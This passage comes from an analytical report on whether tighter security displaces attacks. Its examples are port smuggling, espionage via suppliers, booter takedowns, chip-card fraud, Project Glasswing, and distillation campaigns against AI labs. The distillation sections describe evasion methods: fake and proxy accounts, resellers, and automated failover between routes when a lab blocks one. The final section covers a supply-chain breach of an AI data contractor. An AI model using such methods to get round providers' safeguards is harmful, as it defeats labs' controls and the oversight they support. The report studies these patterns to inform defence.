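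Official bodies differ in how confident they are that trafficking has shifted. UNRIC states that it moved in 2024 from the large North Sea ports to south-western Europe, through smaller ports. According to Riehle (2026), in *Europol Report Highlights Shift in Maritime Cocaine Trafficking*, Europol similarly concluded that pressure on the main ports led smugglers to bypass them with transfers at sea, semi-submersible boats and private vessels. EUDA's *Understanding Europe’s drug situation in 2026* (2026) mentions more reports of smuggling through smaller ports but adds that "no firm conclusions can be drawn at this stage". That caution seems right about how much traffic moved, but it is hard to doubt that some did, since police, customs and researchers with their own sources in the trade all describe it.

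Riehle partly credits the fall in seizures at the large ports to the European Ports Alliance, a partnership of ports, companies and authorities that the EU launched in January 2024. But seizures at Rotterdam began falling two years earlier, so the Alliance can't have started the decline there. Prosecutors in Rotterdam announced that 2024 was the third year in a row with less cocaine found.

The Alliance began with major ports. Wahl reports in *Extension of European Ports Alliance Planned* that by July 2025 the European Commission and the Danish government wanted to expand it because crime had shifted to smaller ports. EUDA found that some ports outside the Alliance were significant targets. It also found that nine of the Alliance's 33 members did not appear to report drug seizures to the international customs database, so nobody could use that database to tell whether traffic had moved to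 those nine.

The Commission has since introduced a strategy that covers staff as well as places. It includes a framework for background checks on port workers and closer alignment of customs controls across EU ports, according to PortEconomics' *Commission unveils new EU ports strategy*. In November 2026 France launched a wider network of seaports, customs authorities and international organisations with G7 backing, according to Schuler's *G7 Launches Global Port Security Network to Combat Drug Trafficking* (2026). It is too early to tell whether either measure has reduced smuggling.

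### Spies who enter through a supplier

Intelligence services don't publish data comparable to the seizure and price figures on smuggling, so the evidence on espionage is mostly individual cases that victims, investigators or prosecutors have made public. The best-known cases involve suppliers.

In March 2011 the American security company RSA announced that intruders had stolen information about SecurID, its system of small devices that generate login codes. Many defence contractors used these codes, so a stolen password alone was not enough to get into their networks. Two months later hackers attacked the aircraft and weapons maker Lockheed Martin, and RSA confirmed that they had used the stolen information. Lockheed said it had stopped them before they took any customer or programme data. A senior American intelligence official later blamed China for the breach at RSA.

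In the Cloud Hopper campaign, hackers reached their targets through managed service providers, companies that run other firms' computer systems. In an indictment from December 2018, American prosecutors accused two members of a Chinese hacking group, APT10, of working with China's Ministry of State Security. They said the group had stolen from more than 45 technology companies and government agencies, starting in about 2006. They said that from about 2014 it also broke into service providers and used their access to reach clients in at least 12 countries.

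Spies can also switch to less closely monitored devices within a single victim's network. Companies have installed software that watches for suspicious behaviour on laptops and servers, but routers and other network devices usually can't run it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. It reports that espionage groups deliberately targeted such devices, and that some intercepted passwords and other data there without having to touch an ordinary computer. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2024 Special Report* (2024) had already listed targeting these devices as a growing habit of attackers linked to China.

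All three cases involve an alternative route, but that alone isn't enough to make them displacement. They vary in how well they meet the three conditions for displacement.

| Case | Had security risen at the original target? | Did the same attackers switch? | Would they otherwise have attacked the original target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Probably, because login codes had made stolen passwords less useful | Probably, because the stolen information was used against Lockheed | Probably, because that information was useful mainly against RSA's customers |
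| Cloud Hopper | Not established | In part, because the group had earlier robbed companies directly | Unclear, because one provider gave access to many clients |
| Network devices | Yes, on ordinary computers | Not established for particular groups | Unclear, because the devices carry valuable data anyway |

RSA is the strongest case, because a spy would have little apparent reason to steal the workings of a login system except to get past it. Going through RSA delayed the attackers and gave Lockheed a chance to catch them, so the displaced attack seems to have achieved less against Lockheed than an undetected direct one would have. But RSA's other customers faced the same risk until it replaced their devices.

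The Cloud Hopper hackers may have targeted service providers because it was efficient, since such providers, like Fireworks, attract thieves however well their clients protect themselves. If better security among the clients did push the hackers towards the providers, the displacement was malign, because each break-in exposed many clients at once.

The move to network devices looks more like a response to defences. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes attackers exploiting the devices' lack of support for security tools. But Mandiant sees only intrusions that somebody has noticed and asked it to investigate. If security software quickly stops spies on ordinary computers, fewer of those attempts will become Mandiant cases, and network devices will make up a larger share of its cases even if the spies' choices haven't changed.

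Late discovery is another difficulty. Kutscher reports that espionage intrusions went undiscovered for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for intrusions of all kinds. In some cases a hidden program stayed on network devices for nearly 400 days, while many companies keep their logs for only 90 days. Investigators may then be unable to tell how or when the intruder got in. Without that date, they can't tell whether the attack came before or after another company improved its security.

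### Motive, resources and acceptable targets

Reviews of street crime typically find little displacement, but these cases suggest that organised attackers adapt more readily. The clearest difference is motive. Fewer than half of the burglars Bennett and Wright interviewed said they would look for another target after a setback. But a smuggler with a tonne of cocaine in South America makes most of his money only if it reaches Europe, and an intelligence officer ordered to obtain a particular technology must still obtain it after a failed attempt.

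Resources let these attackers wait, hire insiders and accept failures. People in the cocaine trade described seizures to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime as "calculated losses". If customs officers find one shipment in five, whatever its size, a smuggler who sends a tonne in one container has a 20% chance of losing everything. If he divides it among ten containers, he still expects to lose 200 kg, but the chance of losing everything falls to about one in ten million if the inspections are independent. Spies also benefit from spreading their attempts, since they may need only one success. But resources don't remove every limit. In another study that CREST reviewed, pirates changed their tactics when ships and ports improved their protection. Changing tactics takes money and time that attackers could have spent on something else.

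The number of acceptable targets affects where attackers go. Smugglers have many substitute targets, because cocaine can enter through any port with a road to its customers and about 300 EU ports can handle containers. Terrorists who want hostages can find them in aircraft, buildings or cars. A spy who wants one company's secrets has no substitute target, but may be able to reach them through the company's suppliers, network devices or staff. For an AI model, distillation is another route.

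States therefore won't all respond the same way when the leading lab improves its security. A state that already has good models may want only the leader's latest work, and will look for other ways to get it. A state that is years behind may be satisfied with any recent model, so securing only the leader could send it to trailing labs, much as smugglers may shift to smaller ports.

None of this proves that the displaced share is larger for organised attackers than for ordinary criminals. The rough 22% from the port data is lower than the share of prevented bank robberies that moved to other branches in Italy, though the true figure could be several times higher. There is better evidence that organised attackers change their methods and recruit insiders, responses that most studies of street crime hardly examined.

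Even complete records of espionage against AI companies might not show whether securing the leading lab pushes theft to weaker targets. Suppose spies steal from an average of two AI suppliers a year. By chance alone, they would steal from four or more in about one year in seven, so a doubling in the year after the leading lab improved its security would be weak evidence of displacement. A change in a government's aims can also lead to both better security at the lab and more attacks on its suppliers. If a state decides to catch up in AI, it may send spies to the lab and its suppliers at once, while the lab hears of the decision and strengthens its defences. Attacks on the suppliers would then rise after the lab's improvements even if those improvements had diverted no spies.

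## Cybercrime after takedowns, new laws and better defences

Distance and unfamiliar surroundings keep many burglars from moving to new targets. Distance hardly matters to hackers, but familiarity may still matter, because they have to know of another target, tool or marketplace before they can switch to it.

Some cybercrime leaves millions of records, so researchers can measure how attackers respond to a crackdown much better than they can measure how spies respond. Most of this research concerns denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. These attacks steal nothing, and police believe that many of the people who buy them are minors, so the research is a better guide to opportunistic hackers than to intelligence services.

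### A treaty that only some countries joined

The 2001 Convention on Cybercrime was the first international treaty against computer crime. Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang studied its effect using a sample of denial-of-service attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Attacks fell by at least 11.8% in countries that enforced the convention, but there was no similar fall in countries that joined and opted out of international cooperation. The convention also displaced attacks to countries that had not signed it, according to a summary by HKUST (2017), a university in Hong Kong. One likely reason is that police often need help from abroad to catch an attacker, so attackers run less risk when they target countries without that help.

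Two other studies looked at where attacks came from. Wang and Kim (2009), in *Cyber Attacks*, covered 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and estimated that joining the convention cut attacks from a country by 16 to 25%. Png, Wang and Wang (2008), in *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement*, compared the number of attacks around the time of an enforcement action with a prediction of how many would have occurred otherwise. They found only limited evidence that enforcement reduced attacks from within the same country, but strong evidence that American enforcement increased attacks from other countries.

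That increase may have happened because foreign hackers took over from Americans (perpetrator displacement), or because the Americans kept going but worked through computers abroad (tactical displacement). The recorded origin of an attack is usually the location of a computer, and the person controlling it may live somewhere else.

Countries also chose when to join the convention, and those that joined may have been improving their policing anyway. That explains the displacement less well, since better policing at home gives no obvious reason for attacks to rise elsewhere.

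### Taking down attack-for-hire websites

Websites called booters sell denial-of-service attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. When police seize a booter, they remove a tool without protecting any particular victim, so displacement here means that customers switch to another seller or another kind of attack.

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues used honeypots to count attacks. Honeypots are decoy machines that attackers mistake for computers they can use to amplify their traffic. The researchers modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the season and a rising trend. They looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction and checked what the police had been doing. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) used a similar model for two later police operations, with four sources of attack data. They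 also recorded visits to the seized sites, whose addresses police had redirected to a page the researchers ran.

The last column of the table is each fall multiplied by its duration. For example, a 30% fall that lasts 13 weeks prevents about as many attacks as normally happen in 3.9 weeks.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Attacks prevented, in weeks of normal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hacking site HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
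| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter at the time, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
| Police seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear fall | – | – |

Closing a site where customers compared sellers seems to have achieved more than removing the largest seller. But Collier and colleagues first found falls in attacks and then looked for police actions that matched them, so they could have credited the police with a fall that had another cause. Vu and colleagues warn that attacks often decline around Christmas, so the figure for December 2022 may overstate the effect of the seizures.

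In December 2022 police took 48 booters offline, about half of those operating. Twenty-three never returned, but the other 25 did, half of them within 19 hours and most under nearly the same name. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back, half of them within 42 hours. The first operation had apparently driven out the less committed sellers, just as immobilisers had deterred casual car thieves.

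Their customers were slower to return, and visits to the revived sites stayed 80 to 90% below the old level. About a quarter of visitors to the seized sites tried more than one of them, so at least that many knew of an alternative. The rest may have gone straight to a booter that police had missed, but the researchers could not observe this. Collier and colleagues cite a similar case, in which PayPal closed accounts linked to booters and only 11% of one large booter's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin.

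Attacks nevertheless returned to their previous level within about six weeks, so other sellers or other methods must have replaced the lost business. In December 2018 the FBI closed two of the three leading booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the recovering market. In 2022 the two largest booters escaped closure but grew no faster than before, and many small new ones took up the lost business. Some small sellers stopped working properly under the sudden rush of customers, so a shortage of capacity can delay displacement even when customers are willing to move.

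Some attackers also changed their method. From March 2019, the attack counts that booters published kept growing, while the honeypots recorded little growth. Collier and colleagues believe that attackers were moving to networks of hijacked computers, which send traffic directly and bypass the honeypots. A researcher with only the honeypot data would have mistaken part of this shift for a lasting fall in crime.

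Language barriers seem to partly limit how far crime moves online, as distance does for street crime. The FBI's operation in December 2018 had no measurable effect on attacks in France, where a large French-speaking market probably had its own sellers. If so, English-speaking customers could have used the French sites, but most didn't know about them or couldn't read them.

Newcomers are easier to put off than existing customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets kept rising. Within a few months of the campaign's end, attacks on British targets began to grow again. Adverts like these would not deter a foreign intelligence service, which already knows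 that hacking is illegal.

### Chip cards and online purchases

Chips in payment cards defend against one use of a stolen secret but not another. Anyone who copies a card's magnetic stripe can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so data copied from one purchase is useless at a till that requires the chip. The chip doesn't protect online purchases, where the buyer types in the card number.

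In October 2015 the American card networks made shops without chip readers liable for most fraud with counterfeit cards. The Federal Reserve's estimates show what happened next:

| Card fraud in the United States | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | −$0.77 billion |
| Remote, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | +$1.17 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion | +$0.40 billion |

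Remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion while in-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion. Some criminals surely moved online, but online shopping was also growing, and fraud would have grown with it. If remote fraud would have risen by $0.4 billion anyway, displacement accounts for the other $0.77 billion and cancels out the entire in-person decline, but if it would have risen by the full $1.17 billion anyway, there was no displacement. Two years of totals aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

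When Britain adopted chip cards about a decade earlier, criminals also moved their fraud abroad. They copied the stripes of British cards and used the duplicates in countries whose tills did not yet read chips. According to the British card industry, losses from this fraud more than doubled between 2004 and 2008, then fell by about two thirds by 2011. The fall came as more countries adopted chips and banks improved their checks on foreign purchases. This spatial displacement lasted for years rather than weeks because replacing a country's card readers is slow.

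### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Through the programme, called Project Glasswing, members such as Microsoft, Google and Apple could check their own code and open-source software. Other firms had to rely on weaker models, so the programme is an unusually close parallel to securing an industry's leaders first.

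Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 Glasswing members with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules bar from all its models. He counted the flaws listed in public databases for each firm's products during the six months before and after the launch. If the counts would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, any extra growth among the members is the effect of access.

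Members' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 more flaws per member each month. The increase was larger for flaws that could cause serious damage. But the estimate for Mythos Preview fell to about 63% when Mosk allowed for an earlier Anthropic model that the Chinese firms also lacked. Members' disclosures rose by about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China, measured over a shorter period.

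Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who look for flaws in other companies' products, often for a payment called a bug bounty. They had no access to Mythos Preview and had to compete with it. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. The researchers were no more likely to stop working. Part of the benefit therefore spread to companies outside the programme.

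That benefit was probably small. Before the launch, the 981 researchers who mainly studied members' code each found a flaw in other firms' code only about once every four years on average. Even if that rate rose to two and a half times its earlier level, they would find fewer than 30 additional flaws a month, compared with roughly 470 extra disclosures a month at the members. Some of the decline in the number of flaws they found in members' code may also have started before the launch.

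These researchers are defenders, so their move helped the firms they turned to. Criminals who search for flaws have similar skills, and if Glasswing makes members' code less rewarding for them too, they could move just as readily and harm the firms they turn to. Mosk found no sign of this yet. Of the flaws that members disclosed each month, attackers used about 6.5 within three months of disclosure, both before and after the launch. That number also did not change relative to the number for the 26 large firms outside China, although it should have if attackers had moved from one group to the other.

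The share of members' flaws that attackers exploited fell, but this doesn't mean there were fewer attacks. If attackers keep exploiting 6.5 flaws a month while members' disclosures rise from 380 to 630 a month, the share falls from 1.7% to 1.0%. The members removed many flaws that attackers weren't using, and some of those might have become useful to attackers later.

Mosk's count rules out a doubling of attacks on members, but it is too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared many of the methods they used in those six months. As with the police trials, the period may be too short to show attackers moving to other targets.

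### Software that everyone shares

Fixing a flaw in widely used software can protect everyone who uses it. A leading lab, its cloud host and its rivals are likely to run much of the same open-source software. If one of them finds a flaw and gets it fixed, a thief who relied on that flaw can no longer use it against any company that has installed the fix, including weaker ones. But isolated servers and strict staff checks, like a steering lock on a car, protect only the organisation that has them.

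The first stage of spreading a fix seems to work well. Mosk found that the organisations that package the Linux operating system for users typically shipped fixes for members' flaws within a day, as they had before the launch. Members also repaired flaws reported by an outside programme at least about as quickly as before. But Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them, so repairs may still be falling behind discoveries.

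The last stage, installing the fixes, depends on users, and Mosk could not observe when they did it. Attackers also learn where to look when a flaw is published. The number of members' flaws with public attack code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. A contractor that takes three months to update its machines may therefore be easier to steal from during those months than it was before the leading lab discovered the flaw.

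## Copying models through queries: the distillation campaigns

A competitor may need only an account to imitate a lab's model, because the model's answers make good training material. Breaking into the lab's servers takes a software flaw, a password or an insider. American officials and AI companies have accused Chinese developers of distillation (training one model on another's answers) on a huge scale. Their accusations include the most direct public evidence that people who take from AI companies switch to another means of access when one is blocked.

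### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to write better software. It sends a few hundred thousand programming problems to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It discards the programs that don't run and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability it gives to each successive word of the teacher's answers. With enough examples, the student also gets better at similar problems that the teacher never answered.

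A lab that distils its own model can train the student on the probability the teacher gave each possible next word. An outsider usually sees only the chosen word, so it needs more answers to learn as much.

The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had Anthropic's model, Claude, score answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such scores in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A student model learns more from seeing this reasoning than from the answer alone.

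Distillation transfers the skills that the questions cover. It does not copy the weights, and the imitator still needs its own partly trained model, chips and engineers. The resulting model is usually worse than the original. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that foreign developers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models this way, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In the economic models, V is lower for distillation than for stolen weights. But as with a stolen file, a lab cannot recall the saved answers.

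Safeguards may not transfer either. An imitator that wants Claude's programming skill does not need to collect the answers in which Claude refuses to help with a weapon. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) as an example, accusing it of distilling the cyber skills of leading American models.

Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and researchers distil models that others have released for anyone to use. The accusations here are that companies copied a competitor's model against its terms of use, often through fake accounts.

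### The accusations

In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accused other companies of distilling their models. OpenAI told a US House committee in a letter that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" that DeepSeek used to evade its defences, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims DeepSeek Distilled US Models To Gain an Edge*. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

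The White House followed on 23 April with a memorandum from Kratsios to the heads of federal agencies. In it, he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). He also promised to share intelligence about the campaigns with American companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

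On 8 September the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

| Company | Period | American models | Main skills sought |
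|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning and specialised tasks such as legal work |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Software engineering and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Software engineering and customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Coding and work as an agent |
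| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT | Cyber skills, according to Anthropic |

Moonshot's targets included Claude Fable 5, then among Anthropic's most advanced models, so the campaigns reached the frontier as well as older systems.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek first released R1 that January. Either the dates are wrong or the agencies mean later versions of R1 and V3.

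Their claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work is also hard to check. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would come to about 150 million tokens at 1,000 tokens each, while developers train large models on trillions. A small set of well-chosen answers can still matter a lot, and DeepSeek may have taken far more from other labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the published figures don't measure how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation.

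Anthropic and OpenAI have a stake in these accusations because they compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports to China. The agencies may have relied partly on the same companies' records, so their advisory may not be independent confirmation. But Anthropic describes specific evidence, including network addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and reports from other firms that had seen the same operators.

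### The replies, and whether this is theft

China rejected the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the April memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The six companies did not respond to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The foreign ministry in Beijing dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears", Stan reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

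The agencies write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than saying that the government ordered or paid for them. At least one large Chinese company seems to have chosen not to distill rivals' models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). The distillers are therefore better understood as commercial competitors than as an intelligence service under orders, though a state could benefit from what they learn.

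American politicians often call the practice theft. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that in April a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions against those responsible. Critics see a double standard. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that authors, artists and news organisations are suing American labs for allegedly training on their work without permission, and that AI developers commonly distil one another's systems for legitimate purposes.

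The dispute is mostly about training on a model's answers. The accusations also include opening accounts with stolen payment cards, which few people would defend. But a company that pays for the answers and then trains on them has broken a contract, and whether it has also stolen something is a harder legal question. The competitive loss to the leading lab is the same whether or not the law treats the training as theft.

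### Routes around a block

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese developer that wants to distil it needs a way round that restriction. The simplest is an account that hides the user's identity. Developers can also go through cloud companies, which offer American models to their own customers, or aggregators, which give access to many labs' models through one service. Some aggregators remove the information that identifies the original user. Grey-market resellers, known as transfer stations, also forward queries from users in places where the labs do not operate.

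Resellers make it hard to block a particular customer. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. Each account can also look ordinary. Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Lawfare puts the campaign at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is 640,000 a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which is no more than a busy programmer might make.

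Some developers may not need to query the model themselves. Anthropic's later reporting covers seven Chinese labs, some of which bought transcripts of other users' conversations from resellers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Such transcripts are less useful than answers to chosen questions, but a lab that looks only for suspicious questions would not notice the sale.

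The clearest evidence of displacement is in the advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI, which lists "automated failover between pathways during blocking attempts" among the distillers' more advanced methods. When a lab blocked one route, the operators' software automatically sent the requests through another. OpenAI's letter describes a slower version, in which users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees tried to get round OpenAI's restrictions by reaching its models through outside services that masked where the requests came from, according to Taipei Times (2026).

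### What kind of displacement this is

Automatic failover comes close to meeting all three conditions for displacement. When a lab closes a route, the same operator opens another, and he would almost certainly have kept using the first if it had stayed open. None of the supplier breaches in the espionage record shows an attacker's choice so directly.

This is tactical displacement, since the distiller still wants the same model's answers and only changes how he gets them, going through a cloud provider or reseller instead of the lab. Answers from a reseller are as good for training as answers straight from the lab, so R, the loss from a displaced attack relative to the original, is close to 1. Blocking a route then helps only to the extent that it makes the distiller give up, pay more or lose time.

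Using several routes is not always displacement, however. The agencies also say the companies spread their requests across providers from the start to avoid detection. A company that loses one of its five routes may carry on with the other four, which is displacement only if it sends more requests through them than it would have otherwise. The companies also copied from several American labs at once, like the well-funded service in the economic models that attacks every worthwhile target. If one lab stops them, the others may see no increase, because the companies were already taking all they wanted from those labs.

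MiniMax changed its target because a more valuable model became available, raising V, and not because any defence had improved. Anthropic released the model while MiniMax's campaign was under way, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to it. The episode still suggests that distillers can switch targets much faster than most burglars or spies.

None of this shows that better protection for weights caused the campaigns. They had begun by late 2024, and there is no public sign that the labs had just made their weights much harder to steal, or that these companies had tried to steal them and failed. Distillation would also appeal to a competitor however well a lab protected its weights, because it is cheap, usually works and carries less legal risk than a break-in. Still, some developers might not have bothered with distillation if they could have obtained the weights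 easily. As labs secure their weights further, distillation will be an obvious fallback for anyone who can't steal them.

### Did the blocked traffic come back?

Anthropic reported larger distillation campaigns as 2026 went on. The largest it reported in February involved 13 million exchanges, and the largest it reported in June involved 28.8 million. By September, according to ClawBeat, it had attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, though that total may include some it reported in June. The counts could have risen even if Anthropic's bans discouraged distillers, because the periods differ in length, demand for Claude's answers was probably growing, and Anthropic was getting better at finding distillers. The counts therefore can't show how much of the traffic came from operators that Anthropic had already blocked.

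In October, Anthropic reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data distillers collected from Claude by around 90 to 99%. The safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, and the figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). A distiller who settled for Claude's final answers, or turned to another lab's model, could therefore have kept working without affecting the figure. The equivalent in a policing trial would be measuring the fall in crime on the treated streets without counting crime on the streets around them. The figure is good evidence that the defences work against what they were built to stop, but it does not measure D, the share of blocked attacks that move elsewhere.

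Hidden defences might push fewer distillers to other labs than visible ones would. The agencies recommend that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which makes the data they collect less valuable. If distillers can't tell which labs do this, they may come to distrust every lab's answers, much as hidden LoJack trackers also protected cars without them. But the agencies also say that some distillers test answers for signs of such countermeasures, and a distiller who detects altered answers can move to another lab. The Next Web objects that a lab will sometimes suspect an innocent customer, who will then get worse answers without knowing it.

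Labs, cloud companies and aggregators would have to compare records to measure how much blocked traffic returns. Distillers send thousands of variations on the same question, so investigators could look for the same patterns at other providers in the weeks before and after a block. Suppose a lab blocks a network that was making a million exchanges a week. If matching traffic then rises by 300,000 a week through resellers of the same model and by 100,000 at other labs, D is 0.4. Three quarters of the displaced traffic has taken an alternative route to the lab's own model, and the rest has gone to substitute targets.

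A lab could improve on this by choosing at random which of the networks it has found to block first, then watching the others for a few weeks to see how much traffic was growing anyway. The remaining distillers would keep collecting answers during that time, but a lab that can't block every network at once loses little by choosing the order at random. The lab should also run its newest detection software on its old records, so that it doesn't mistake better detection for more distillation.

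Testing whether securing weights leads to distillation would be harder. Researchers would need counts of distillation at labs that did and didn't tighten their protection of weights, and the dates of those changes, which labs keep confidential. Even with that data, cause would be hard to establish, because a lab tends to improve its security when its models become more valuable, and more valuable models also attract distillers. The most convincing evidence would be a record of an organisation that tried to steal a lab's weights, failed and then started to distil the model.

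## Breaches at contractors, evaluators, cloud hosts and chip firms

Distillation gives an imitator a lab's answers, but not its weights or training methods. Anyone who wants the weights or methods and can't break into the lab can try the companies that help it train, test and run its models. Intruders got into several such companies in 2026, and one group used a restricted model through a vendor. None of these cases clearly meets all three conditions for displacement.

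### Mercor, a data contractor

Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to write and grade training examples for AI companies, which have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its instructions and examples can reveal which skills a lab is trying to improve and how the lab chooses data and grades answers. These are algorithmic secrets, and Mercor may hold some from each of these competitors.

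The intruders reached Mercor in several steps. A hacking group known as TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. That gave the group the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free tool that connects applications to AI models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). On 24 March 2026, altered versions of LiteLLM were on a public software site for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). These versions collected passwords and access keys, including keys to cloud accounts, from computers that installed them. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that an intruder then had access to some of the company's systems until 30 March and downloaded data.

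Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the extortion gang Lapsus$ later claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors at work. Mercor (2026) gave its own account in June, after an investigation with outside specialists.

| What was taken | Claims by the gang, plaintiffs or press | Mercor's account |
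|---|---|---|
| Total | Up to 4 terabytes | No figure |
| Source code | 939 gigabytes | Not mentioned |
| Personal data | Records of more than 40,000 people | Sensitive data on "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
| Customers' secrets | Possibly rules for choosing and labelling data, and training strategies | "Very limited" impact, because many customers use their own platforms |

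The two accounts of the personal data are compatible, since 40,000 people are less than 1% of five million. The customers' secrets are harder to judge. If many customers worked on their own platforms, others presumably worked on Mercor's. Mercor shared its findings about each customer only with that customer, so outsiders can't tell whether the intruder got a useful training method or only fragments of one.

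Meta paused its work with Mercor and later said it had ended the relationship after a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI said the breach did not affect its users' data, according to Benzinga. Anthropic declined to comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

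In June Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July Mercor was in early talks about an investment that would value it at $20 billion, twice its value the previous October. Losing Meta does not seem to have done Mercor lasting damage, which fits the economic prediction that a contractor has too little reason to protect its customers' secrets.

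The Mercor breach does not meet the test for displacement. We found no public sign that the labs had just become harder to steal from, and TeamPCP attacked a piece of software, LiteLLM, rather than a chosen company. People and automated systems download LiteLLM about 97 million times a month, or roughly 90,000 times in an average 40 minutes. Mercor called itself one of thousands of companies affected. The earlier attack on Trivy also led to a breach at the European Commission, which has no valuable AI model to steal. Mercor's customers probably mattered only later, when someone chose which victims to extort.

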